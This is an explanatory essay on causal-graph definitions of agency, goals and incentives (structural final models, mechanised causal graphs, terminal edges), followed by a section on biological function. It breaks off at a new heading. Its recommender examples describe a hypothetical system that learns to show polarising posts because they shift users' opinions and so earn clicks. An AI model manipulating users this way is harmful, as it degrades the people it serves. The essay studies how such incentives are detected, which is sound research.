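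2. In the copy, replace the equation for the action with a rule f, whose input is the value of Y in the original.

The result is a structural final model. For the heater it looks like this:

```
without the agent:   weather ──→ temperature ←── heater
                                     │
                                     ↓
with the agent:                   heater⋆ ──→ temperature⋆ ←── weather⋆
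```

Statisticians already use pairs of graphs like this, called twin graphs, to answer counterfactual questions. They normally treat the original as the observed world and the copy as the imaginary one, but Compagno and Zennaro reverse these roles. Arrows between the graphs run only from the original to the copy, so there can be no loop.

### Has somebody turned on the heater?

The original graph implies that weather and heating are unrelated. If the records show that the heater tends to run in bad weather, either the graph lacks an arrow or someone is controlling the heater. The structural final model explains the second possibility. Weather and weather⋆ have the same background factors, weather affects temperature, and temperature affects heater⋆, so heater⋆ and weather⋆ are related although neither causes the other.

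In the simulation, the weather is good (1) or bad (0) and the heater is on (1) or off (0), each with even odds. Temperature is their sum plus a tiny amount of noise. The agent turns the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5. With 10,000 simulated records, a statistical test detected no relation between weather and heating without the agent, and a clear one with it.

The equations also show how well the agent heats the room. There are four equally likely cases:

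| Weather | Heater without agent | Temperature without agent | Heater with agent | Temperature with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | on | 2 | off | 1 |
| good | off | 1 | off | 1 |
| bad | on | 1 | off | 0 |
| bad | off | 0 | on | 1 |

The room is cold a quarter of the time with or without the agent. In the third case, the heater would have come on by itself and warmed the room, but the agent turns it off because its rule depends on the warmth and not on the source of the warmth. If the heater never came on by itself, only the second and fourth cases would remain, and the agent would keep the room warm in all weather. The test therefore detects that something is controlling the heater, whether or not that control makes the room warm more often.

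Compagno and Zennaro recognize that the method would miss some agents, such as a person who switched the heater at random, creating no link with the weather, or one who always did what the heater would have done anyway. It could also detect an agent where there is none, because a heater wired to an outdoor thermometer would produce the same link. The method therefore works only if researchers are sure that their causal graph isn't missing an arrow.

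### Why do people smoke?

Once researchers know that there is an agent, they can look for its aim by intervening on each effect in turn. Compagno and Zennaro's smoking simulation, which measures lung damage by tar deposits, uses the equations Pleasure = 1 + 0.5 × Smoking + noise and Tar = 0.3 × Smoking + noise. Without the agent, a coin toss decides whether smoking occurs. It is hard to say what this means, since smoking, unlike a heater turning on, requires an agent. With the agent, smoking occurs if pleasure in the original copy is above 1, about 60 per cent of the time. Fixing tar at 0 left the smoking unchanged, but fixing pleasure at 0 stopped it, so Compagno and Zennaro conclude that the agent smokes for pleasure.

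Effects that form a chain are harder to test separately, because blocking one can also block those that follow. Compagno gives the example of people who do sport, which makes them lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. Sport also wins them medals, and banning them from competitions would test whether they want medals. But preventing weight loss would also prevent fitness, so if people then gave up sport, either could have been the aim. Compagno suggests blocking fitness while still allowing weight loss, for example with a diet that contains no protein. If people then stop, they wanted fitness or something that follows from it. If they continue, the aim may have been to lose weight. The same approach would test whether a gardener wants wet soil or growth, because a gardener who wants growth can still wet a bed of dead seed but has no reason to.

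### What the second copy leaves out

Compagno and Zennaro's definition can't represent someone who waters dead seed to make it grow, because their agent knows the true causal graph and its target must be a real effect of the action. Garrabrant's formula can represent this case because its input can be a false prediction.

Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the agent acts much faster than the background factors change. This is reasonable for the heater, since the weather hardly changes while someone walks across the room to turn it on, but less so for a gardener who waters in June so that plants will grow in August. They say that if conditions do change in the meantime, a model with time steps is necessary after all.

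The definition covers one action with one target, so it can't represent Alice giving to charity for three reasons at once. Compagno and Zennaro leave multiple targets for later work. They also note that checking every combination of effects would quickly become impractical; ten effects already have 1,023 combinations.

Finally, the rule f can be any function of the target, since Compagno and Zennaro don't require agents to be rational. This lets them study someone who smokes in order to damage their lungs, but it also allows for a person who turns on the heater only when the room would be warm anyway. In an appendix, they say a goal-directed agent should make some state as likely as possible, but their definition of an intentional intervention doesn't include this condition.

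### Responding and aiming

An action can respond to an effect that isn't its aim. Some smokers enjoy cigarettes but limit themselves because of the tar. If the tar disappeared, they would smoke more, so an experimenter who looked only for a change in smoking would count tar as an aim. The direction of the change helps distinguish tar from pleasure, since removing the pleasure would make them smoke less. The instrumental control incentive has the same weakness as looking only for a change, because it also includes effects that the agent would rather avoid.

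An action can also depend on an effect that the agent uses only as a sign. Suppose a gardener waters until the path gets muddy, because by then the bed has usually had enough. If a neighbour covers the path with gravel, the mud never appears and the gardener waters for longer, even though the gardener never wanted mud. A gardener who knew about the gravel would stop relying on the path, so an experimenter testing whether an effect is a goal would have to make sure the agent knew about the intervention.

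The simulated smoker raises a further difficulty, because the rule depends on how much pleasure there is, not on how much smoking adds. We can compare it with a different rule, on which a person smokes whenever smoking would increase their pleasure. Using the same equations, the two rules lead to these rates of smoking:

| Intervention | Smokes if pleasure is above 1 | Smokes if smoking adds pleasure |
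|---|---|---|
| None | about 60% | 100% |
| Tar fixed at 0 | about 60% | 100% |
| Pleasure fixed at 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Pleasure fixed at 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Smoking no longer affects pleasure, which still varies | 50% | 0% |

Compagno and Zennaro's two interventions, one on tar and one setting pleasure to 0, lead to the same conclusion for both rules, but the last two rows distinguish them. Someone who smokes for pleasure has no reason to smoke when the pleasure is certain anyway, or when smoking adds nothing to it. The simulated smoker always smokes in the first case and half the time in the second.

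The rule in the right-hand column depends on what pleasure would be both with and without smoking, so a single value from the unobserved copy isn't enough. Its input is a function from actions to outcomes, as in (A → B) → A. The arrow for this dependence has to start at the link between smoking and pleasure, which is possible if the rule behind each variable has its own node, called a mechanism variable.

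## Can experiments show which variables are decisions and which are goals?

Mechanism variables let a graph show that a gardener's watering policy responds to how plants grow, without an arrow from this year's growth back to the watering. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in an experimental procedure that produces an influence diagram with the decisions and utilities marked, so the analyst doesn't have to know them beforehand.

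Kenton and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues contrast this definition with one by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who look for a goal that gives a short description of what a system actually does. The rock might pass that test, because its effect is just what someone who wanted less water would choose. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) has since adopted the 2022 definition under the name "functional agency".

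### Rules as nodes

In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its ordinary causes. For example, the mechanism variable for wet soil is the rule that the soil gets wet if it is watered or rained on, and a neighbour who mixes sand into the soil changes that rule. The mechanism variable for a decision is the agent's policy. Philip Dawid drew nodes like these in 2002 but didn't consider arrows between them. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues added such arrows to diagrams with several agents, because a player may choose a policy in response to the rules of the game and the other players' policies.

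The mechanism variables can form loops, although the ordinary variables still can't. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Each person's best policy depends on the other's, so arrows run in both directions between the two policies. This game has three equilibria: both choose the opera, both choose football, or both choose at random with the right odds. Hammond and colleagues allow for several solutions and ask what holds in all of them, while Kenton and colleagues assume there is only one.

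### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can move right and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip left and find the cheese there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), so it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A mouse that chooses left succeeds only 30 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). Changing either the ice or the placement of the cheese can reverse this:

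| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

If the mouse knows about these changes, its policy changes with them. In the graph, arrows therefore run from the ice and the placement of the cheese to the policy:

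```
ordinary variables:    direction ──→ position ──→ cheese
rules behind them:     policy        ice          placement

arrows between rules:  ice ───────→ policy
                       placement ─→ policy
```

The change has to be large enough to alter the mouse's choice. If the chance of finding cheese on the right fell from 0.9 to 0.6, choosing right would still succeed 55 per cent of the time, and the mouse would have no reason to turn left. An experimenter who tried only this change would not detect the arrow.

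The mouse also needs a chance to learn about the change. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, they intervene on an ordinary variable, and the mouse will go right as usual. To intervene on the mechanism variable, the experimenter has to move the cheese on every trial and wait until the mouse has adapted. Hammond and colleagues similarly distinguish between interventions made before and after the players choose their policies. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this distinction to games in which each player knows about only some of the interventions.

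Kenton and colleagues show how such arrows arise from ordinary learning, with the example of a program that repeatedly pulls one of several levers and gets a reward. The odds of a reward affect the first round's reward, which affects the second round's policy. Leaving the first round's lever and reward out of the graph turns this path into a direct arrow from the odds to the policy. Merging the two rounds then makes the arrow seem to run backwards, from the rule for an effect to the rule for its cause, although every arrow in the original graph ran forwards in time. Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, generalises this derivation to other learning processes, but notes that not every model derived this way represents an agent.

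By this definition, a program that no longer changes after training isn't an agent by itself. The program and its training process together may be an agent, much as a thermostat and its designer together may be.

### Separating goals from means

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the placement of the cheese, but the mouse wants only the cheese, and its position is a means of getting it. To show this, an experimenter can make getting the cheese independent of position, for example by giving the mouse cheese on nine trials out of ten regardless of where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care which way it slips, and its policy stops responding to the ice.

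Kenton and colleagues call this a structural mechanism intervention, which means a change to a variable's rule that makes the variable ignore its ordinary causes. They use such interventions to define terminal edges. Let W and V be two ordinary variables, and W̃ and Ṽ their mechanism variables. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects any other ordinary variable; and
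2. Ṽ does not respond to W̃ when V no longer affects any other ordinary variable.

The first condition tests whether W matters for its own sake. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails it, because the policy stops responding to the ice once position has no effect on the cheese. The arrow from the placement of the cheese passes. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the policy still responds to the placement.

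The second condition tests whether V's rule responds because of V's effects. If someone carried the mouse to a random square regardless of its choice, the choice would make no difference, and the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese. The arrow from the placement also meets this condition, so it is terminal.

Without the second condition, some things that nobody decides would look like decisions. Suppose people dig sand into the tomato bed and some of it always ends up on the path. The rule for mud then responds to the rule for wet soil, even if wet soil has no effect on growth. But mud has no effects in the graph, so this response can't depend on mud's effects. The second condition therefore fails, and the arrow between the two rules isn't terminal.

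This gives the gardener and the potter different graphs. In the gardener's graph, a terminal edge runs from the rule for growth to the policy, while in the potter's it runs from the rule for mud to the policy.

### From experiments to a diagram

The full procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of variables, ordinary or mechanism, change one while holding all the rest fixed. Draw an arrow if the other one changes under at least one setting of the rest.
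2. For each arrow between mechanism variables, carry out the two cutting tests and mark the arrow if it is terminal.
3. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism variable receives a terminal edge, and as a utility if its mechanism variable sends one. Every other variable is a chance variable.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through others.

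For the mouse, direction is a decision, cheese is a utility, and position is a chance variable between them.

An arrow from a variable's rule to the policy doesn't always show that the variable is a means. Suppose the gardener has to decide whether to water without knowing if it has rained. The best policy depends on how often it rains, so there is an arrow from the rule for rain to the policy. That arrow isn't terminal, because the gardener would ignore the rain if wet soil did nothing for the plants. But rain isn't a means, because watering has no effect on it. To find the possible means, one also has to check which variables are downstream of the decision.

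If the gardener can see whether it has rained, the arrow disappears, because watering on dry days is then the best policy however common they are. Kenton and colleagues use a graphical test for such cases, adapted from Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, when they translate an influence diagram back into a mechanised graph. The test checks whether learning a variable's rule could change what the agent expects to gain, given its decision and what it already observes.

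The procedure tries every setting of the other rules, so an arrow shows only that the agent would respond under some of them. In version B of the recommender, opinions have no effect on clicks. But the procedure also tries rules for clicks under which opinions do have an effect, so it draws an arrow from the rule for opinions to the system's policy. The finished graph is therefore no better than an ordinary influence diagram at distinguishing version A from version B.

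The same kind of experiment can separate them if the experimenter varies only the rule for opinions and leaves the rule for clicks unchanged. In version A, the system switches to ordinary posts if polarising ones stop changing people's opinions, because polarising posts would then get 5 clicks and ordinary posts 10. In versions B and C, it keeps showing polarising posts whatever the rule for opinions.

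Terminal edges also mark things an agent cares about but didn't act for. Bob, who burned his garage for the insurance, slightly regretted the loss of Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway and the garage couldn't burn, he would do whatever spared the car. The procedure tests this setting too, so the car becomes a utility node even though its loss was a side effect of the actual fire. The graph also doesn't show whether an agent wants more or less of something. A mouse that avoided cheese would have the same graph as the cheese-loving mouse, because it would change direction in the same circumstances, only to go the opposite way.

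### When does the procedure give the right answer?

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct influence diagram from any system that satisfies five assumptions:

1. *Every agent can affect its own utility, and no two agents share one.* More exactly, suppose one draws an arrow from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected cluster must then contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
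2. *Agents always choose the best policy.* They do so in every situation and after every change to the rules, so they have to know about the changes.
3. *Agents break ties in a fixed way.* If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in some order. Otherwise it might switch for no reason, and the experimenter would mistake this for a response.
4. *Only decisions have mechanism variables that receive terminal edges.* Other rules may depend on each other, but not in the way that the procedure uses to identify decisions.
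5. *Experimenters can change any rule as they like.* They can make a variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, or not at all.

The proof that every utility is labelled correctly uses the chain of copying variables from the completeness proof for instrumental control incentives. With this chain, the best decision is 1, but if the experimenter reverses the last rule in the chain, the agent chooses 0. This response doesn't depend on any further effects of the utility, and it disappears if the decision has no effects, so the arrow is terminal.

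If a variable isn't a utility, changing its rule can't make any policy better or worse once the experimenter has cut the variable off from its effects. An agent that always chooses the best policy and breaks ties in a fixed way therefore won't change its policy, so there is no terminal edge from the variable to any decision.

Real agents meet these assumptions only roughly. A gardener who keeps watering dead seeds because she believes they will sprout isn't responding to the actual rule for growth, so an experiment might find no arrow from growth to watering. Experimenters also can't make a plant grow by any rule they choose. Kenton and colleagues say that under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

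The theorem also applies only to systems that an influence diagram describes correctly. It doesn't show that a variable the procedure labels as a decision belongs to an agent in any richer sense. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that any variable counts as the decision of a perfectly rational agent that assigns the same utility to every outcome. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose policy changes in response to some change in the other rules, which excludes objects such as rocks.

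### A recommender with a model of its user

The mechanised graph can reveal incentives that an influence diagram leaves out. Everitt, Carey and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, the model describes the user's initial opinions:

```
initial opinion ──→ user model ····→ posts ──→ predicted clicks
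       │                 │             │               ↑
       │                 └─────────────┼───────────────┘
       │                               ↓
       └───────────────────────→ later opinion
```

The posts still influence the user's later opinion, but no path leads from that opinion to predicted clicks. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the later opinion, and the design looks safe.

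Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. Companies commonly train such models on records of earlier users' clicks. Suppose those users behaved as in version A of the recommender, where polarising posts got more clicks only because they changed people's opinions. A model trained on these records will predict more clicks for polarising posts, so the recommender will choose those. If polarising posts had left opinions unchanged, the records would show more clicks on ordinary posts, and the recommender would choose them instead.

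In the mechanised graph, one arrow runs from the rule for later opinions to the rule for predicted clicks, and a second runs from that rule to the recommender's policy. The system therefore adapts to how its posts change people's opinions, even though no user's later opinion affects that user's predicted clicks. If the predictions come from a procedure that doesn't use such records, the first arrow is absent and the design may be safe. The influence diagram is the same in both cases.

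Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the graphical test for incentives only if no mechanism variables other than policies have incoming arrows. To check this, an analyst needs to know how engineers built or trained each part of the system, which an influence diagram doesn't record.

It isn't always clear what should count as a mechanism variable. In a comment on the forum post *Discovering Agents*, which summarises the paper, a reader argues that the user model is already a mechanism variable because it describes how the user's opinions work, yet it appears among the ordinary variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly objects that the mouse example contains an agent if its graph includes mechanism variables but not if it omits them, although both graphs describe essentially the same system. The decision and goal labels also depend on which ordinary variables the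 graph includes, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any definition of agency will depend on such choices to some extent.

### An actor and its critic

In actor-critic learning, a common way of training AI systems, one component chooses actions and another estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues consider a version with a single step:

```
action ──→ state ──→ reward ──→ critic's utility
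   │                                  ↑
   └──→ predicted reward ─────────────┘
               ↑
           estimates
```

The critic chooses the estimates, and its utility is higher when the predicted reward is closer to the actual reward. The actor chooses the action, and its utility is the predicted reward.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that one could reasonably treat the critic as the only agent and the action as a chance variable. Every path from the critic's estimates to its utility then runs through the predicted reward, and none through the state or the actual reward, so the test for instrumental control incentives would imply that the system has no incentive to influence either. But the system as a whole clearly learns to take actions that lead to high rewards.

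To see where the diagram goes wrong, suppose going left brings a reward of 2 and going right brings 5. The critic learns these values, and the actor goes right. An experimenter then swaps the rewards. If the critic's estimates stay fixed, the actor still goes right, so there is no direct arrow from the reward rule to the actor's policy. If the critic can learn, it raises its estimate for going left and the actor switches, so the reward rule influences the actor's policy through the critic's policy.

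The actor's policy also receives a terminal edge from the rule for the predicted reward, so the procedure labels the action as a decision and finds two agents. This corrects the mistake but doesn't recover the missing incentive, because the definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a definition for several agents should include the joint influence of the actor and critic.

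They also give a coarser diagram, action → state → reward, in which a single agent maximises the reward and has an incentive to control the state. Jørgensen and colleagues have since proved that this diagram is a valid abstraction of the two-agent diagram. Roughly, this means that changing a rule in the detailed model gives the same distribution of actions, states and rewards as making the corresponding change in the coarse one. The actor and the critic can therefore have separate goals while the system they form pursues a third goal.

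Not every group forms a single agent in this way. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that voted on how much to pollute. They modelled each country as one agent to predict how pollution would change if, for example, a tax changed the citizens' preferences. When each country took the median vote, the predictions had 89 per cent less error than a forecast of no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the predictions were 9 per cent worse than that forecast. Whether a country behaves like an agent therefore depends partly on how it turns its citizens' votes into a decision.

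In the other direction, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarse variable isn't a non-trivial agent if it combines several detailed variables whose rules don't respond to anything. The result requires the coarse model to be able to reproduce every relevant change and to keep the details of the coarse variable's causes.

### Shared goals and indirect influence

The procedure can fail when two agents want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues' example is an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to infer them from the person's actions. The robot and the person have the same utility, so terminal edges run from the utility's rule to both of their policies. The procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, although the robot doesn't know what the person wants. Kenton and colleagues consider the mechanised graph correct, and the mistake comes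 from grouping the decisions by their connections.

The procedure can also miss an agent altogether if its decision affects its utility only through someone else's policy. Suppose a gardener leaves a biscuit for a dog in the shed or on the porch, and the dog goes to one of them without knowing where the biscuit is. The gardener wants the dog in the shed, away from the tomatoes. On any given day, moving the biscuit won't change where the dog goes. But if the biscuit is always in the shed, the dog will learn to go there.

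The gardener's policy affects the gardener's utility by changing the dog's policy, and so where the dog goes. There is no ordinary path from the placement of the biscuit to that utility. But the procedure holds the dog's policy fixed when it tests the gardener's, so the gardener gains nothing by choosing one place over the other and has no reason to respond to any change. The procedure therefore labels both the placement of the biscuit and whether the dog is in the shed as chance variables, as far as the gardener's goal is concerned.

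Jørgensen and colleagues define "first mover rationality" for agents that expect others to adapt to their policies. In this sense, the gardener would be rational to leave biscuits in the shed. But applying the definition requires specifying which other variables the gardener regards as agents and what the gardener thinks they want.

A similar question arises in decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes between choosing an action and choosing a policy, using Newcomb's problem. In this problem, you can take either a closed box or both that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

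The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so changing your action alone can't affect its contents, and taking both boxes always gets you an extra $1,000. But the prediction depends on your policy, and a policy of taking one box earns $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory evaluates the action and recommends taking both boxes, while functional decision theory evaluates the policy and recommends taking one. Changing the predictor's reliability might therefore change the behavior of an agent that follows functional decision theory but not one that follows causal decision theory, even if both want only money.

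### Why agents break the independence of mechanisms

Much research on learning causal structure from data assumes that causal mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but altitude affects air temperature in the same way in all of them.

The mouse breaks both parts of the principle. Changing the ice changes the mouse's policy, and someone who knows only that the mouse always chooses right can infer something about the ice and the cheese. Choosing right is best only if the mouse usually moves as it chose and the cheese is usually on the right, or if neither is true. The policy therefore carries information about the two rules jointly, though not about either one alone.

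Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for an agent's policy and for any rule that the policy responds to. Methods that rely on it may therefore give wrong results on social data, or on data from AI systems that are still learning. For instance, a researcher comparing towns with different bus fares couldn't assume that people in every town chose between buses and cars by the same rule. Kenton and colleagues hope their procedure can identify the mechanisms that depend on each other, so that researchers can still assume the rest are independent.

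## Can biological function be drawn as a causal graph?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Biologists call pumping its function and the sound a by-product, which is much like the distinction between growth and mud. But no gardener chose the heart for its pumping, so there is no plan to ask about and no policy to watch. A graph of the body as it works today looks like this:

```
heart ──→ pumping ──→ circulation ──→ survival
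  └─────→ sound
```

One could define a trait's function as whichever of its effects leads to survival. Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, lists cases that a similar proposal by the philosopher Carl Hempel gets wrong. Heart sounds can help people survive because doctors use them to diagnose disease, but making sounds isn't the heart's function. Adrenaline speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that isn't its function either. In some species of salmon, using the reproductive organs kills the fish, yet those organs still have a function. A causal path from an effect to survival is therefore not enough to make the effect a function, and not always necessary.

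### There because of what it does

Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) starts from the question of why the heart is there. For Wright, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. The heart's function is to pump rather than to thump, because hearts are there because they pump.

Drawn directly as a graph, Wright's analysis gives a loop, heart → pumping → heart, with the same fault as the loop from growth back to watering. A heart exists before its first beat, so its own pumping can't have produced it. Cummins also complains that Wright leaves the word "because" unexplained. He says that if hearts are in some sense there because they pump, that sense needs analysis as much as "function" does.

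Godfrey-Smith (1993) nevertheless credits Wright's article with redirecting the whole debate, and regards much later work as a refinement of it, in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*. Some of the people doing that work disagree. For example, Millikan (1989) writes in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that her account doesn't overlap with Wright's at all. Wright's "because", which Koons defended, is in the present tense, whereas Millikan's refers to what earlier hearts did and so needs only ordinary causes in the past.

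### Following a heart through the generations

Millikan's definition has two parts, which she gives in rough form. An item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, partly because of the features it copies, and if it exists because they did F. It can also have F as a "derived" function, if it comes from a device whose own function is to get F done by making such items. Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines the function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Both are accounts of selected-effect functions, and both remove the loop by adding generations to the graph:

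```
ancestors:  genes ──→ pumping ──→ survival ──→ share carrying the genes
              └─────→ sound                              │

↓
today:                                                 genes ──→ pumping

└─────→ sound
```

This example uses invented numbers to show how the arrows work. Suppose 10 per cent of a population carry a variant that makes the heart pump harder and beat louder. Carriers survive to breed with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.5. All survivors have the same number of offspring, which inherit the parent's version. Out of 100 animals, 8 carriers and 45 others survive, so carriers make up 8/53 of the next generation, or about 15 per cent. The odds of carrying the variant are multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each generation, so the share of carriers reaches 54 per cent after five generations and 92 per cent after ten.

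If pumping had no influence on survival, carriers would also survive with probability 0.5. Then 5 carriers and 45 others would survive, and the share of carriers would stay at 10 per cent. The louder beat never influenced survival, so making the same assumption about it would change nothing. The share of carriers responds to the rule for survival much as the mouse's policy responds to the ice, except that a population adapts by some of its members dying.

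As with the smoker's tar, the direction of the response matters. If the louder beat attracted predators, silencing it might raise the carriers' survival from 0.8 to 0.9 and their share to 17 per cent. The variant would spread despite its sound.

The graph also contains a chain of means. The heart pumps, which moves the blood, which feeds the tissues, which keeps the animal alive. Cutting the chain at any point stops the variant from spreading, so the test alone can't show which link is the function. Some philosophers reserve the word "function" for the first link, since the heart does the pumping itself, while feeding the tissues also takes lungs and a gut.

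In an influence diagram, an analyst has to choose the utility node. Reproduction has a similar place at the end of the chain in this graph, but nobody has to choose it, because only differences in reproduction change which genes are common. This gives the distinction between pumping and sound a basis outside the analyst's interests, though it doesn't make reproduction anyone's goal.

### What did selection act on?

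Biologists often describe such changes with the Price equation, which George Price published in the 1970s. Let zᵢ be 1 if animal i carries the variant and 0 if not, let wᵢ be its number of successful offspring, and let w be the population's average. The change in the share of carriers is

Δz = Cov(wᵢ/w, zᵢ) + Exp(wᵢδᵢ)/w

The covariance, Cov, measures how much more carriers reproduce than the rest. Exp is an average, and δᵢ is the difference between an animal and its offspring, which mutation, for example, can cause. In the example, δᵢ is always 0 and the covariance is 0.051, which is the rise from 10 to 15 per cent.

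But every carrier has both the stronger pumping and the louder beat. If zᵢ recorded the loud beat instead, the equation would give the same 0.051. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, relate this problem to Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. There was selection *of* loud hearts, since they became more common, but selection *for* loudness would require that loudness cause the difference in reproduction. The equation is a statistical identity, and only a causal model can specify which trait caused that difference.

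Okasha and Otsuka show that even measuring selection's contribution requires a causal assumption. Suppose a tenth of the carriers' offspring lose the variant through mutation, so the variant's share rises from 10 per cent to only 13.6. Without mutation it would have reached 15.1, so mutation lowers the share by 1.5 points. Without selection it would have fallen to 9, so selection adds 4.6. These contributions sum to 3.1 points, but the actual rise is 3.6, because mutation removes more copies when more carriers breed. Calculating the share without selection requires assuming that an animal's survival doesn't alter its own genes. This assumption is realistic, but it isn't in the equation. Glymour (2026) criticises the counterfactual approach and argues that partial derivatives, which measure how the result responds to small changes in each term, give a better causal account.

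In *Causal Foundations of Evolutionary Genetics*, Otsuka (2014) derives the standard equations from causal models with simple assumptions about selection and reproduction. Otsuka had already used this approach in *Integrating proximate/ultimate causation* (2013) to connect two kinds of explanation that the biologist Ernst Mayr separated in 1961: proximate explanations, which describe how a heart develops and works, and ultimate explanations, which describe why evolution favoured hearts like that. According to Otsuka, selective pressure travels along the proximate causal links between an organism's traits.

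For example, suppose that an extra millimetre of heart muscle raises the heart's output by 2 units, and that each unit adds 0.1 to the expected number of offspring. Feeding the extra muscle reduces that number by 0.05. The pressure on muscle thickness is then 2 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15. If a change in development made the muscle stiffer, so that an extra millimetre added only 1 unit of output, the pressure would fall to 0.05, even though each unit of output still added 0.1 offspring. A model with only thickness and offspring would include the 0.15 but could not predict the fall. Including the traits between thickness and offspring also shows what the thickness is good for.

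It is harder to fill in such a graph from data on living animals. *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) unrolls a causal graph over many generations. In each generation, heritable factors influence traits, traits influence each other and the chance of reproducing, and the heritable factors pass to the next generation with some mutation. Every animal alive today comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced. This history creates correlations between all the traits that influenced reproduction, including those that influenced it only through other traits.

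Dai and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the form of the equations, the pattern of correlations can sometimes rule out a trait's involvement in selection but can never confirm it, because a graph with extra causal arrows between the traits and no selection always fits the pattern equally well. Data from several environments let researchers settle the direction of more arrows but don't remove this limit. In a large set of bird measurements, the method found that beak shape didn't appear to be involved in selection, and that any selection probably acted on traits such as wings and legs. Although the model simplifies considerably by assuming that each trait has its own separately inherited factor, the result suggests that biologists need evidence about the past, or about how traits work, before they can draw the selection arrows.

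### Explaining what a body can do

Cummins argues that a part's function explains what the system containing it can do, not why the part is present. He therefore thinks that looking for the heart's function in its past rests on a mistake.

His argument against the historical view concerns how organisms get their parts. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, although their problem is too little water, and its presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both. An organism has the sac because its inherited genetic plan specifies one. Mutation produces such plans regardless of what they will be good for, and selection only removes the bad ones.

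This is true of the first carrier in the example, whose stronger heart came from a mutation and not from any benefit. It is less convincing about the population, because pumping raised the chance that an animal picked at random carried the variant from 10 per cent before selection to 92 per cent ten generations later. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* likewise argues against Cummins that functions can help to explain causally why evolved structures are present. Selection does not explain where the variant first came from, or perhaps why one particular animal has it, since that animal inherited it from its parents.

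Cummins defines function without reference to history. The function of x in a system s is to do F, relative to an analysis of some capacity of s, if x can do F and the analysis correctly explains the capacity partly by x's ability to do F. His example is an assembly line. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function is whichever of them helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, the same worker may have two functions.

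As a graph, the analysis is a set of ordinary arrows leading to a capacity that someone has chosen to explain, marked here with brackets:

```
heart pumps ───→ blood moves ──────→ [supplying the tissues]
heart thumps ──→ throbbing sound ──→ [making noise at various tempos]
```

Both rows are true. Cummins himself notes that the heart contributes the beat to the "circulatory noise" of mammals, and asks whether its function is therefore to make a throbbing sound. He answers that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that it explains a sophisticated capacity by a complex organisation of simpler abilities of a different kind. An analysis of circulatory noise fails this standard because the noise is only a sum of smaller noises. He accepts that this standard makes function a matter of degree.

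The standard rules out dull analyses, but it measures how much an analysis explains, not what the part is for. In Millikan's example of the water cycle, clouds make rain that fills the rivers and keeps the soil moist. Making rain is arguably the clouds' function relative to that cycle, yet clouds have no purpose. The bracketed node has to come from outside the graph, as the utility node did in an influence diagram. If someone chose to explain how heartbeats soothe a baby, the sound would have a function, and Cummins allows that it could have one in a psychological explanation.

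### Parts that keep each other going

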